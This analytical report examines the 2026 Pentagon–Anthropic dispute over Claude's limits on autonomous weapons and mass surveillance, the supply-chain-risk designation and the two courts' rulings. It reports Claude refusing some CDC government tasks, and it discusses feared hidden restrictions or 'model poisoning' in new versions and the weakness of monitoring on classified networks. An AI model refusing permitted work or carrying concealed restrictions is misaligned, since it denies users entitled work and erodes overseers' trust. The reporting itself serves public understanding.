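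Thirty-five people wrote to the leaders of the armed services committees in Congress on March 5. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) contains the letter and the signatories' names. They included former CIA director Michael Hayden, three former secretaries of the Navy or the Air Force, several retired admirals, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the chief executive of Inflection AI. Some came from conservative or free-market groups and others from the left, so Trump's description of Anthropic as a "radical left" company does not explain its support.

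They called it "a category error" to use a power meant to counter foreign infiltration against an American company that had refused to drop safeguards. They warned that technology companies would avoid government work if a disagreement over terms could ruin them, and that this would weaken the country in its competition with China. They also defended the two limits as mainstream, writing that the Pentagon's own policies "echo the sentiment" of both. This was a slight overstatement, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires high-level review but does not forbid them.

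The signatories agreed with the Pentagon that Anthropic should not set the rules for the military, but they wrote that Congress should define and enforce the limits, "not the outcome of a contract dispute". Lawfare, a legal publication that Albergotti quoted, likewise complained of "bilateral haggling between a defense secretary and a startup CEO". Congress is also elected, so this answers the claim that an elected government should decide. But Congress had not acted, and until it did, the choice was between the Pentagon's judgment and whatever terms a supplier could obtain.

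McIntyre reports in *Anthropic digs in on maintaining guardrails* that the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim accused Hegseth of using the Defense Production Act to "extort American companies". Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, said that Congress should weigh in on a tool that might allow mass surveillance, according to the same article. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the Pentagon of trying to "bully" a leading company.

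Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers.

Salamander sided with the Pentagon. After hearing Michael's account, he wrote that the decision "became unavoidable" from the standpoint of military operations. Most of his reasons concern restrictions that planners cannot work with. They justify dropping Claude, but they do not explain why the Pentagon also had to declare Anthropic a security risk.

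In June the administration adopted a milder remedy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, a presidential memorandum lets the government end contracts with technology suppliers that repeatedly act against its policy. It also bans "unauthorized or unlawful" AI surveillance of American citizens. This ban does not settle the argument over bulk data, because Amodei objected to surveillance that the law allows.

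## Do the limits give a private company a say in military operations?

Anthropic says they don't, because it restricts two categories of use and leaves every particular operation to the military. The public record mostly supports this, since nobody has produced evidence that the company objected to an operation or tried to stop one. But someone has to apply the limits to real missions, and whoever decides what the limits mean gains some influence over those missions.

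### The position of March 5

In his post of February 27, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the armed forces. Three days later, Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic, by insisting on terms stricter than the law, "seeks to grant itself an operational veto", as quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

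Amodei replied on March 5 that "operational decision-making" belongs to the military and that neither Anthropic nor any other company should take part in it. He added that the two limits concern "high-level usage areas". He had already written on February 26 that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations" or tried to restrict Claude "in an ad hoc manner".

Amodei claims that Anthropic sets general rules and does not judge particular military actions. For example, a general rule might bar Claude from controlling weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic can write that rule without knowing about any mission, and it applies whether or not the company approves of the mission. Barring Claude from helping with tonight's raid would be a judgment on a particular action, because nobody could make that decision without knowing about the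 raid.

A company could disguise a judgment about a particular war as a general rule. If Anthropic let Claude help plan attacks on one government but forbade the same planning against another, it would have a say in which wars the Pentagon fights. But neither of Anthropic's two limits mentions an enemy, a region or a campaign.

Still, a general rule affects operations, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons takes an option away from every commander, including in battles Anthropic never imagined. Hegseth and Michael were right about that, but "veto" is a poor word for it. A veto is the power to reject individual proposals, and the Pentagon does not send Anthropic its plans. The Pentagon would be buying a product it had agreed not to use for two purposes, and it could buy another instead. Anthropic told the appeals court it had never challenged the department's right to choose its contractors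 and negotiate its terms.

### Limits on other products

Albergotti, a journalist at Semafor, refined Michael's aircraft comparison in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026), using the example of a fighter jet. He wrote that a manufacturer may warn that the jet becomes unreliable above a certain G force, meaning when it turns or accelerates too hard. But the manufacturer doesn't ask the military to guarantee that no pilot will ever exceed that limit, whereas Anthropic did ask for a guarantee.

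Guarantees of this kind are not unusual, however. The United States sells weapons to other countries on condition that they use them only for certain purposes, such as self-defense. This restricts what the buyer's army may do, but it doesn't put American officials in command of that army. The difference is that an elected government sets those terms, which brings back the Pentagon's complaint about accountability. Wittes thinks a private company is also entitled to decide which uses it will sell a product for, and that a government that dislikes the terms can use a different product.

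Albergotti's other example is much closer to what the Pentagon fears. Elon Musk reportedly cut off access to Starlink, his satellite internet service, during a Ukrainian military operation because he thought the operation would escalate the war. If the report is right, Musk judged a particular operation and stopped his customer from carrying it out as planned.

| Restriction | When the supplier decides | Does it judge a particular operation? |
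|---|---|---|
| Jet maker's warning about G force | Before delivery | No, and the pilot may ignore it |
| Anthropic's two limits | When it signs the contract | No, unless someone disputes what they cover |
| Permission by telephone, as Pentagon officials describe Amodei's answer on missile defense | During the operation | Yes |
| Starlink cutoff, as reported | During the operation | Yes |

### What did Anthropic ask about the Maduro raid?

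In early January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Officials monitored the raid using Palantir software that included Claude. Albergotti judged that Claude played "no meaningful role". People at Palantir had told him that language models usually make up only 10 to 20 percent of a custom Palantir application.

Soon afterwards, according to his report, an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive at one of the two companies' regular check-ins. The executive came away thinking Anthropic disapproved. He was alarmed that the company might resist Claude's use in a military operation, and he told the Pentagon. Several people briefed on the matter said this conversation caused the rupture between Anthropic and the department.

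Accounts of the question differ. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) quotes a senior administration official as saying that Anthropic had asked "whether" the military had used its software, and that this suggested the company "might not approve if it was". Fortune (2026) reported that Michael also described it as a question about whether the raid had involved Claude. The Wall Street Journal's sources, cited in Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, remembered an employee asking a counterpart at Palantir how the military had used the model. That question sounds less like the start of a complaint, since the employee may only have wanted to know if the product worked.

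Anthropic called the Pentagon's account false. Its spokesperson said the company had not discussed particular operations with the Pentagon, or with partners such as Palantir "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Hegseth raised the episode at the February 24 meeting, and Amodei again denied the Pentagon's account, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

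The spokesperson's exception for technical matters is consistent with the milder version. An Anthropic employee could regard "How did Claude do in the raid?" as a technical question, and a Palantir executive who knew Anthropic's reputation could hear disapproval in it. Both sides may have described the same conversation honestly. Nobody has published a recording or a transcript, so this is a guess.

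In a court declaration of March 17, Michael described a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. He seems to have meant the same episode. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, had legal or moral concerns, or had something else in mind. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Neither side disputes that, before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in that situation.

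So Amodei's claim of February 26 holds up, since the evidence shows a question but no objection. However, when Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, he gave a favorable opinion on a particular use in a particular operation. A supplier with no role in operations might have said the matter was none of its business. But the Pentagon was already suspicious and would probably have taken that answer as disapproval.

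In September, the D.C. Circuit wrote that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in "an ongoing overseas military operation", and that this left the department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed. The judges probably meant this episode, which became part of their legal reasoning. Their account is hard to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, where he had written that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use that Anthropic's leadership questioned. If so, he was sure the contract allowed the use but doubted that Anthropic would accept it.

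### The school in Minab

On February 28, one day after Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, the United States began operations against Iran. That day a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) cites Amnesty International's figures of more than 150 dead, at least 120 of them children. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the weapon was probably an American-made Tomahawk missile. As of June, the Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility and was still investigating.

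US Central Command, which directed the campaign, was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them by importance and suggest weapons for them. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude played any part in choosing the school.

Bloomberg asked Amodei about the strike in June. He called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said of Anthropic's models that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". But he said such a use would not have broken Anthropic's rules. The principle was that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought the military had followed it. He also argued that military leaders make terrible mistakes even in the best circumstances.

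His answer follows from the March 5 position. The weapons limit allows software that proposes targets, and which building to hit is an operational decision. Even if Claude had put the school at the top of a list, an officer's approval would have satisfied the limit. A lawful strike and a massacre can both comply with the limit because it governs only who makes the decision.

The Next Web objected that Amodei can't know that the military obeyed the principle if he doesn't know how it used Claude. The objection is partly fair, because he couldn't know how carefully anyone had checked the target. But he said "I think", and he had some grounds for the guess, because people choose a Tomahawk's target and order the launch, and no report suggests that a machine did so here.

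The pace of the campaign makes that a serious question. Central Command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, and reportedly 13,000 by April 6. These numbers don't prove that officers rushed, because many people share the work and planners can prepare target lists long before a war. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, warned that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp" as the process speeds up. Jack Shanahan, the retired lieutenant general who created Project Maven, raised a related concern about adding Claude to the system: "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?"

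### An incoming missile

The third case is a hypothetical incoming missile, which Michael raised with Amodei during the talks. A defense official paraphrased Amodei's reply as "You could call us and we'd work it out" in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), but Anthropic denies that account.

If Amodei did say that, he offered an arrangement in which Anthropic would decide, with minutes left, whether the military could use its own defenses. He later said no company should have that power. If he instead offered a standing exception for missile defense, as people familiar with Anthropic's view told Albergotti, he proposed a general rule with a general exception, and the military would not have had to call Anthropic. The company's later statements fit the second version.

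A standing exception doesn't remove every problem. Anthropic's spokesman said that the proposed wording allowed "missile defense and similar uses". Wittes noted that interceptors are aimed at machines, but that falling debris regularly kills people. An officer who has shot down one missile may also want to destroy the launcher, which has a crew, before it fires another. If it isn't clear from the contract whether that is a similar use, the officer has to guess, ask the Pentagon's lawyers or call Anthropic.

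### Who decides what the rule means?

The Pentagon's supporters argue that this uncertainty gives the supplier influence even if the supplier doesn't want it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed a brief for the Pentagon's side in the Washington appeal. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) complained that the California decision gave too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" created when an AI company "reserves control over lawful military uses". Military planners told Albergotti that they feared finding out during an operation that another company's rule meant they could no longer use a Palantir tool. An officer with that fear may avoid any use close to Anthropic's limits, including uses that Anthropic would allow.

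Anthropic's defenders reply that the company cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude or switch off a model the Pentagon is running, so in practice only the Pentagon can interpret the contract during an operation. Anthropic could complain afterward, but only if it learned how the Pentagon had used Claude.

They can also point out that "all lawful uses" needs interpretation, just as the two limits do. The law of war forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Military lawyers already make that judgment during operations, and it is much harder than determining whether a human approved the strike. The two limits would give these lawyers more to check, but the work would be familiar.

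The answer depends on who makes the final decision about whether a use is within the limits. If the Pentagon does, the limits bind it only as far as it wishes, and Anthropic rejected the draft of late February because it thought the wording had that effect. If Anthropic does, it will sometimes have to rule on a real mission, which Amodei says is not its role. A contract could avoid both results by letting the Pentagon decide during the operation and having a judge or arbitrator review the decision afterwards. A violation could lead to a financial penalty or the end of the contract, but would never interrupt the mission. This would work only if somebody outside the chain of command learned of violations, which is difficult when the missions are secret.

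Anthropic would still have the influence of any important supplier, such as a maker of artillery shells, because it could decline to renew a contract or to provide its next model. That threat matters less when the military has several suppliers. In early 2026, Claude was the only model in use for the Pentagon's most sensitive work, so Pentagon officials had more reason to worry about whether Anthropic would remain a willing supplier than about the wording of two rules. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw policy on AI weapons under President Joe Biden, said in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that the Pentagon did not trust Anthropic to be a reliable vendor and that Anthropic feared misuse of its technology.

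The Pentagon does not object to general rules as such. A senior defense official told the Post that the department keeps a human in the loop in every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons. Like Anthropic's limits, that rule takes an option away from commanders in advance, but nobody calls it a veto because the government made it. Amodei partly accepts this point, arguing in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026) that Congress should set formal guardrails. If it did, the same two limits could bind the Pentagon without giving a company any say.

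### Answerable for strikes it does not examine

Other critics think Anthropic defers too much. The newsletter Nonzero described the attack on Venezuela as a plain violation of international law that killed many people, and regretted that Anthropic, contrary to what some readers believed, had not objected to Claude's part in it. The Next Web called the company's position "structurally contradictory" because Anthropic refused to support autonomous weapons while Claude was part of the platform behind 13,000 strikes. On this view, supplying a targeting system gives Anthropic some responsibility for the targets.

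Anthropic has good reason not to approve strikes in advance, because it arguably isn't competent to judge them. It doesn't have the intelligence reports, it can't question the officers, and nobody elected it. Reviewing target lists would also give it the approval role that Michael accused it of wanting. But it still has reason to learn what happened after a strike, just as a carmaker wants to see the accident report when the brakes may have failed. Anthropic has a special interest in such reports because its main argument for the weapons limit is that Claude makes mistakes, and it needs to know if Claude mistook a school for a military building.

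By every press account, the Anthropic employee asked about the Maduro raid after it was over, and the question still helped ruin the company's relationship with the Pentagon. Six weeks later, Hegseth told Amodei that he would not let any company object to individual use cases, according to Axios. A supplier that gets this reaction to a question will ask fewer questions. The Pentagon is therefore partly responsible for Anthropic's ignorance about Minab, though the company also agreed to sell a model whose use it could not observe.

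Anthropic could do more for the people military operations put at risk without judging individual operations. It could ask the Pentagon to report errors involving Claude, with classified details removed. It could also propose another general rule, such as requiring officers to check every target Claude suggests against a current list of schools and hospitals before approving it. Such a rule would be as "high-level" as Anthropic's two existing limits.

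## How can Anthropic enforce the limits on military networks?

Anthropic mostly can't enforce the limits. Once Claude runs on a classified network, the company cannot see what the Pentagon asks it, change how it behaves or switch it off. Anthropic's technical influence comes earlier, when it trains each version. The Pentagon first claimed that Anthropic could interfere during a military operation. It later dropped that claim and argued that Anthropic might build hidden restrictions into a new version before handing it over.

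### Three kinds of restriction

Both courts identified three kinds of restriction on Claude, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California listed as training, live monitoring and the usage policy.

Anthropic trains restrictions into the model itself. For example, the D.C. Circuit said that Anthropic has disabled Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons. Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a "constitution", a set of principles the company wrote. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, Claude learns to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and to respect "individual privacy and political freedom".

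These restrictions work on a classified network because they are trained into the model, so Claude can refuse a request without a connection to Anthropic. But training only makes a refusal more likely.

The ban on helping with biological and similar weapons is unrelated to the two limits. The principle of respecting privacy is closer to the surveillance limit, and Claude might refuse if someone openly asked it to profile a whole city. But the two limits are hard to teach a model, because they depend on facts that a request may not contain. A request to say whether a vehicle in a photograph is a tank may not show whether an officer will check the answer before anyone fires. A request to summarize one person's movements may not show whether the agency is investigating a spy or tracking everyone in Ohio.

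Live monitoring is much weaker on military networks than elsewhere. In the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts. Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitor can't block a request or affect the model's behavior. The scores might still help an inspector with access look for violations, but Judge Lin did not say who can read them or whether they measure anything related to the two limits.

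The usage policy is the only one of the three that states the limits. Anthropic describes the uses it bans as "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". That description fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance, because Claude may be capable of profiling people. The policy also applies on classified networks, but only as a promise.

| Restriction | Who controls it? | Does it work on a classified network? | Does it cover the two limits? |
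|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic, until it delivers a version | Yes, though not perfectly | At most indirectly |
| Live monitoring | Anthropic in the commercial version, but not once Claude Gov is deployed | It records risk scores but can't intervene | Unclear |
| Usage policy | Anthropic and the customers who agree to it | As a promise that Anthropic can't check | Yes, both |

### When Claude refused government tasks

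Judge Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The best-known incident occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025, and the government's lawyers raised it repeatedly in the California case.

The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, and Judge Lin did not report what the refused prompts asked for. Claude may have mistaken the agency's public health questions about dangerous diseases for an attempt to make a biological weapon, but that is a guess. Anthropic said it worked "promptly" on a solution. In the emails between Amodei and Michael, the company's side described the problem as "almost resolved", so the solution took at least some time. Lin saw no sign that the CDC blamed Anthropic for malice or carelessness or was unhappy with the outcome.

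Nobody has claimed that the CDC's prompts involved autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Lin did not describe any occasion when Claude Gov refused a task for the Pentagon. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, told her court that, apart from the talks over usage terms, government customers had "only ever" given positive feedback on Claude's performance. Ramasamy has an interest in saying so, but the government produced no complaint that contradicted him.

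The CDC case still partly supports the Pentagon's worries, because it shows that a restriction can block legitimate government work without anyone at Anthropic intending it. A public health agency can usually wait for a fix, but a commander in battle may not be able to. However, the problem arose in a version of Claude that Anthropic had not adapted for national security work, so it is weak evidence of how Claude Gov would behave.

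In the dispute over the Maduro raid, which did not involve a refusal by Claude, Michael was worried about what Anthropic might do. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), he wrote that the Anthropic executive's question about the raid "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". At first, he thought the company could stop the software remotely.

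### Could Anthropic switch Claude off?

In his March 2 memorandum, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt someone had crossed its red lines. He also warned of "hidden biases or backdoors" (secret ways into a system). On March 17, he told the California court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

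Ramasamy denied this three days later, writing in a declaration that Anthropic "has never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working" (*Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). The company made the same argument to the appeals court in April, saying it has no access to Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it (Miller and Swift, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, 2026).

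The denial follows from how the Pentagon receives Claude. Anthropic gives the model to the department or one of its main contractors, and Anthropic has no further role in deployment. The deployed model is also static, because its behavior depends on its weights, numbers set during training that do not change as people use it. It therefore does not learn from new data in the way Michael suggested when he warned that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic.

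This evidence came from Anthropic's own executives, but the Pentagon could have challenged it. The Pentagon was running Claude on its own networks and had said it was auditing Anthropic's technology for intrusions. Its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found anything malicious. By the time of the August ruling, they no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, and Judge Lin concluded that the original assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of the technology. Michael may have been thinking of the commercial version, where Anthropic can sometimes intervene.

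Anthropic was therefore right about the kill switch, but the same facts show that it can do little to enforce its limits. Because it can't interfere with a lawful operation, it also can't stop an autonomous weapon or a surveillance program.

### Who approves a new version?

To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Before the Pentagon uses the new model in operations, the department and outside cloud companies test its security and behavior. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

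Anthropic controls how it trains each new version it offers, though the Pentagon chooses whether and when to install it. If the Pentagon rejects a version for refusing too many requests, it must keep using an older one or find another supplier.

The department had already tried to reduce this kind of dependence. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes an August 2025 guide on acquiring intellectual property rights in military AI. The Pentagon can modify and upgrade its systems "with or without" the original contractors only if those contractors grant it the necessary rights. If it had such rights over a language model, along with the weights, computers and expertise, it could retrain the model itself. It would then depend less on a supplier's values, but it would have to take over the supplier's safety work.

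### From remote control to hidden restrictions

The Pentagon's stated concern changed within weeks. On March 24, four days after Ramasamy's denial, Michael submitted another declaration. In its section on Anthropic's access to Claude, he discussed only the risk from updates and no longer claimed that Anthropic might shut the model off. The government later told the California court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". It now feared that Anthropic would secretly change a model before delivering it, so that the model followed the company's views on morality and policy. Its lawyers called this "model poisoning".

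The government took the same position in the D.C. Circuit. According to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' from 'demonstrably false premise'* (2026), Anthropic replied in May that Hegseth had abandoned his claim of an "operational veto" over deployed models. It called his new concern, limitations that the Pentagon's testing might not catch, a "shifting justification".

Michael's original memorandum had touched on the newer concern. It mentioned an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" that might introduce vulnerabilities, and he had cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's guardrails and weights. But his main warning was about interference during operations, and the Pentagon made the newer concern its main argument after that one failed.

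This is the stronger of the two arguments. Anthropic can't reach into a classified network, but it does shape how each version of Claude behaves, and it says so openly. At the May 19 hearing, the judges focused partly on whether the "black box" nature of Anthropic's models justified the designation, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. Katsas accepted the Pentagon's argument in September, concluding that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The court answered the point about the kill switch by saying that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", Bot Mutiny reported. Leaving a model unchanged protects it from interference, but the model soon becomes outdated.

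Judge Lin had given the opposite answer a month earlier. She noted that the Pentagon tests every version on the kinds of tasks it plans to give the model, and had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a hidden restriction. The Pentagon also controls when it installs future versions, so it had time to raise its concerns with Anthropic first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Many suppliers could try to slip an unwanted function into an update, but the Pentagon singled out Anthropic because it no longer trusted the company.

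Tests can't rule out a hidden restriction, because nobody can try every situation in which a model might be used in a war. Hegseth's demand for new models within 30 days of their public release also leaves less time for testing. But the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic would conceal a restriction remained speculation. Anthropic had stated its two limits openly, argued about them for months and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. That record suggests it would disclose any restriction on a new version.

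Hegseth's decision to keep Claude in military use for up to six months also fits the newer concern, about future versions, better. If Anthropic could have shut Claude off during an operation, those six months would have been dangerous, particularly with a war under way in Iran. The Pentagon could safely keep using a version it had already tested if the danger lay only in future versions. The two courts applied different statutes to the question of whether that danger counts as a supply chain risk.

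### What would stop a forbidden use?

Suppose that, under the terms in force before the dispute, a Pentagon agency had started using Claude Gov to profile everyone in a city from purchased data. The usage policy would have forbidden it, and the agency's lawyers or the contractor running the software might have objected. Claude might have refused some requests, but many would have looked like ordinary analysis. The monitor might have recorded high risk scores, but Anthropic would not have seen them.

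If nobody had objected, the program could have run for years without Anthropic's knowledge. If a whistleblower or journalist had exposed it, Anthropic could have protested, sued over the contract or declined to supply the next version, but the copy of Claude already on the network would have kept working.

The two limits therefore depend almost entirely on the contract and on the Pentagon's willingness to honor it. Training adds some protection against plainly abusive requests, but not enough to enforce either limit. The exact wording mattered so much to Anthropic in February because a clause that let the Pentagon set the limits aside would have removed the only restriction that clearly covered both uses.

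Anthropic could try to train the limits into Claude, but the training would probably also block uses that Anthropic accepts. A model that refused all work on targeting would be useless to an officer who reviews each target, and one that refused to combine records on Americans could not help catch a spy. Such training would also strengthen the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic uses model design to control what the military can do. A limit only in a contract avoids that objection but is much easier to break.

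Each side also has to trust the other about something it can't fully check. The Pentagon can't predict everything a model will do from its weights, but it can test the model and refuse to install it. Anthropic has no comparable way to check how the Pentagon uses Claude. An independent inspector with the right clearances could review the Pentagon's records and tell Anthropic only whether the Pentagon had kept to the two limits.

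## Why did two federal courts rule differently?

The two courts applied differently worded laws and disagreed about why Hegseth acted. In California, Judge Lin applied a law about the danger from "an adversary" and found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit applied a law about the danger from "any person" and found that Hegseth had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The wording explains most of the disagreement about supply chain risk, but not why the courts gave opposite answers on free speech and fair procedure.

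### Two definitions of supply chain risk

Both definitions describe someone who tampers with a product in order to spy through it, disrupt it or stop it from working, but a few words differ:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
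| What they might do it to | The design, production, operation or maintenance of a national security system | The same stages, and also the disposal, of information technology products more generally |
| With what effect | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" the system's function | To "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" the product's function or the data on it |

Both courts had the same basic facts. Anthropic is an American company that openly refused to allow two uses of Claude. It trains some restrictions into the model and could train others into the next version.

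Anthropic's conduct fits section 3252 poorly. In the statute, "adversary" would normally mean an enemy, and "subvert" would mean to undermine a system, usually in secret. Anthropic announced its conditions and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

Section 4713 is easier to satisfy. Anthropic is a "person" because American law generally counts companies as persons, so most of the argument is about the verb "manipulate". If the word implies trickery, as in manipulating a witness, openly stated limits fall outside the definition. But it can also mean handling something without any deceit, as when a surgeon manipulates an instrument. In that sense, a company that trains a model to refuse requests is manipulating the model's design, and it denies the customer a function whenever the model refuses.

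The text partly supports each meaning. Sabotage is a hostile act, and "otherwise" suggests that Congress had other hostile acts in mind. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, which would have been unnecessary if all of them already required malice.

### California: open terms are not sabotage

Michael argued in his March memorandum that Anthropic met the definition in section 3252 because its terms went beyond the law and gave it an "operational veto". Lin rejected this argument on August 27 in a ruling for the US District Court for the Northern District of California. She held that Congress had aimed the section at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". She cited a 2010 Senate report that warned of counterfeit or malicious code, and a 2012 Pentagon instruction that described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists,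 or other hostile elements".

The government's lawyers replied that a company that failed to get its way in negotiations might turn to sabotage. Lin found no evidence for that inference. In her view, Anthropic differed from other suppliers only because it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public. If that made a supplier an adversary, the secretary of defense could designate anyone he found arrogant or hard to trust. Her reading of section 3252 is convincing because the term "adversary" must exclude some suppliers to have any meaning.

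Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps that the section and its regulations require. Hegseth had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they would not work, but the identical letters he sent to six congressional committees didn't discuss any. The regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He told the court that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganization.

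The most obvious less intrusive measure was to stop buying Claude. The government objected that Anthropic could still have reached Pentagon systems as a subcontractor. Lin answered that Michael had not raised this concern in his memorandum. She added that ordinary procurement rules seemed to address it by restricting subcontracts above $45,000 with companies the government has barred. Those rules exempt off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude, so the objection had some merit. But Hegseth had to consider such questions before he acted, and the record did not show that he had.

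Lin concluded that the official reasons were a pretext. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, Michael's justification is dated the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal papers on Tuesday. The government pointed to a case in which the Supreme Court had let an agency start with a preference and explain its decision later. Lin noted that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering the question.

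She also found the government's later conduct hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Starting in April, officials discussed with Anthropic how agencies could use its new model, Mythos, for cybersecurity and other purposes.

Lin had signaled her doubts at a hearing on July 30. Both sides agreed that she could decide the case on the written record, according to Parloff, who followed the hearing for Lawfare. *Judge* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, quotes her saying that the record had "gotten worse for the government". The government's lawyers argued at the hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to Anthropic's competitors too.

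### What California left the Pentagon free to do

Lin found unlawful not only the designation under section 3252 but also Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's announcement of February 27. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic, but he had never withdrawn it. Lin held that eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, had exceeded their legal authority when they cut off Anthropic. She ruled for five others, including NASA, on that claim because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

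Lin's injunction of March 26 allowed the Pentagon to choose another AI supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic, and it can still do so. It could have dropped Claude the next day over the lack of an "all lawful uses" clause, as long as it followed the ordinary rules and did not punish the company for its speech.

### Washington: the April order and the May hearing

The D.C. Circuit first considered the section 4713 designation when Anthropic asked the court to suspend it during the case. On April 8 the three judges refused, without deciding whether the designation was lawful. They wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that they had found no precedent that helped much.

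The judges instead compared the harm to each side. They thought Anthropic's losses would be mostly financial, since the company had not shown that the dispute had made it speak less. They also cited signs that the refusal had helped it commercially, including Amodei's remark to employees that Claude was second in the app store. A suspension would have made the military keep dealing with "an unwanted vendor" during a war, which the judges considered a much heavier burden than "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

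This reasoning partly explains why the courts ruled differently in the spring. Lin's March injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, but the D.C. Circuit judges believed that a suspension would have more or less required it to.

The judges also told both sides to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery. At the May 19 hearing, Katsas and Rao focused on this question. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice. The three judges' votes in September largely matched their remarks at the hearing.

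### The majority: what Anthropic does, not why

Katsas wrote the September 25 opinion, which Rao joined. They read "manipulate" in its neutral sense, "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and took "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, had supported Anthropic in the case. Under the majority's reading, a supplier can be a risk without acting secretly or from a bad motive, and the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

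Applying that test, the D.C. Circuit majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude presented a risk covered by the statute. It cited Claude's built-in restrictions, its refusals of some government tasks and the dispute over a military operation.

In the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon, Thayer had similarly argued that a supplier creates an operational risk if it can withhold critical technology, alter it, or attach conditions to it, even if it intends no sabotage. This is correct as a description of military needs, because a commander whose software won't carry out a task has the same problem whatever the supplier's motive.

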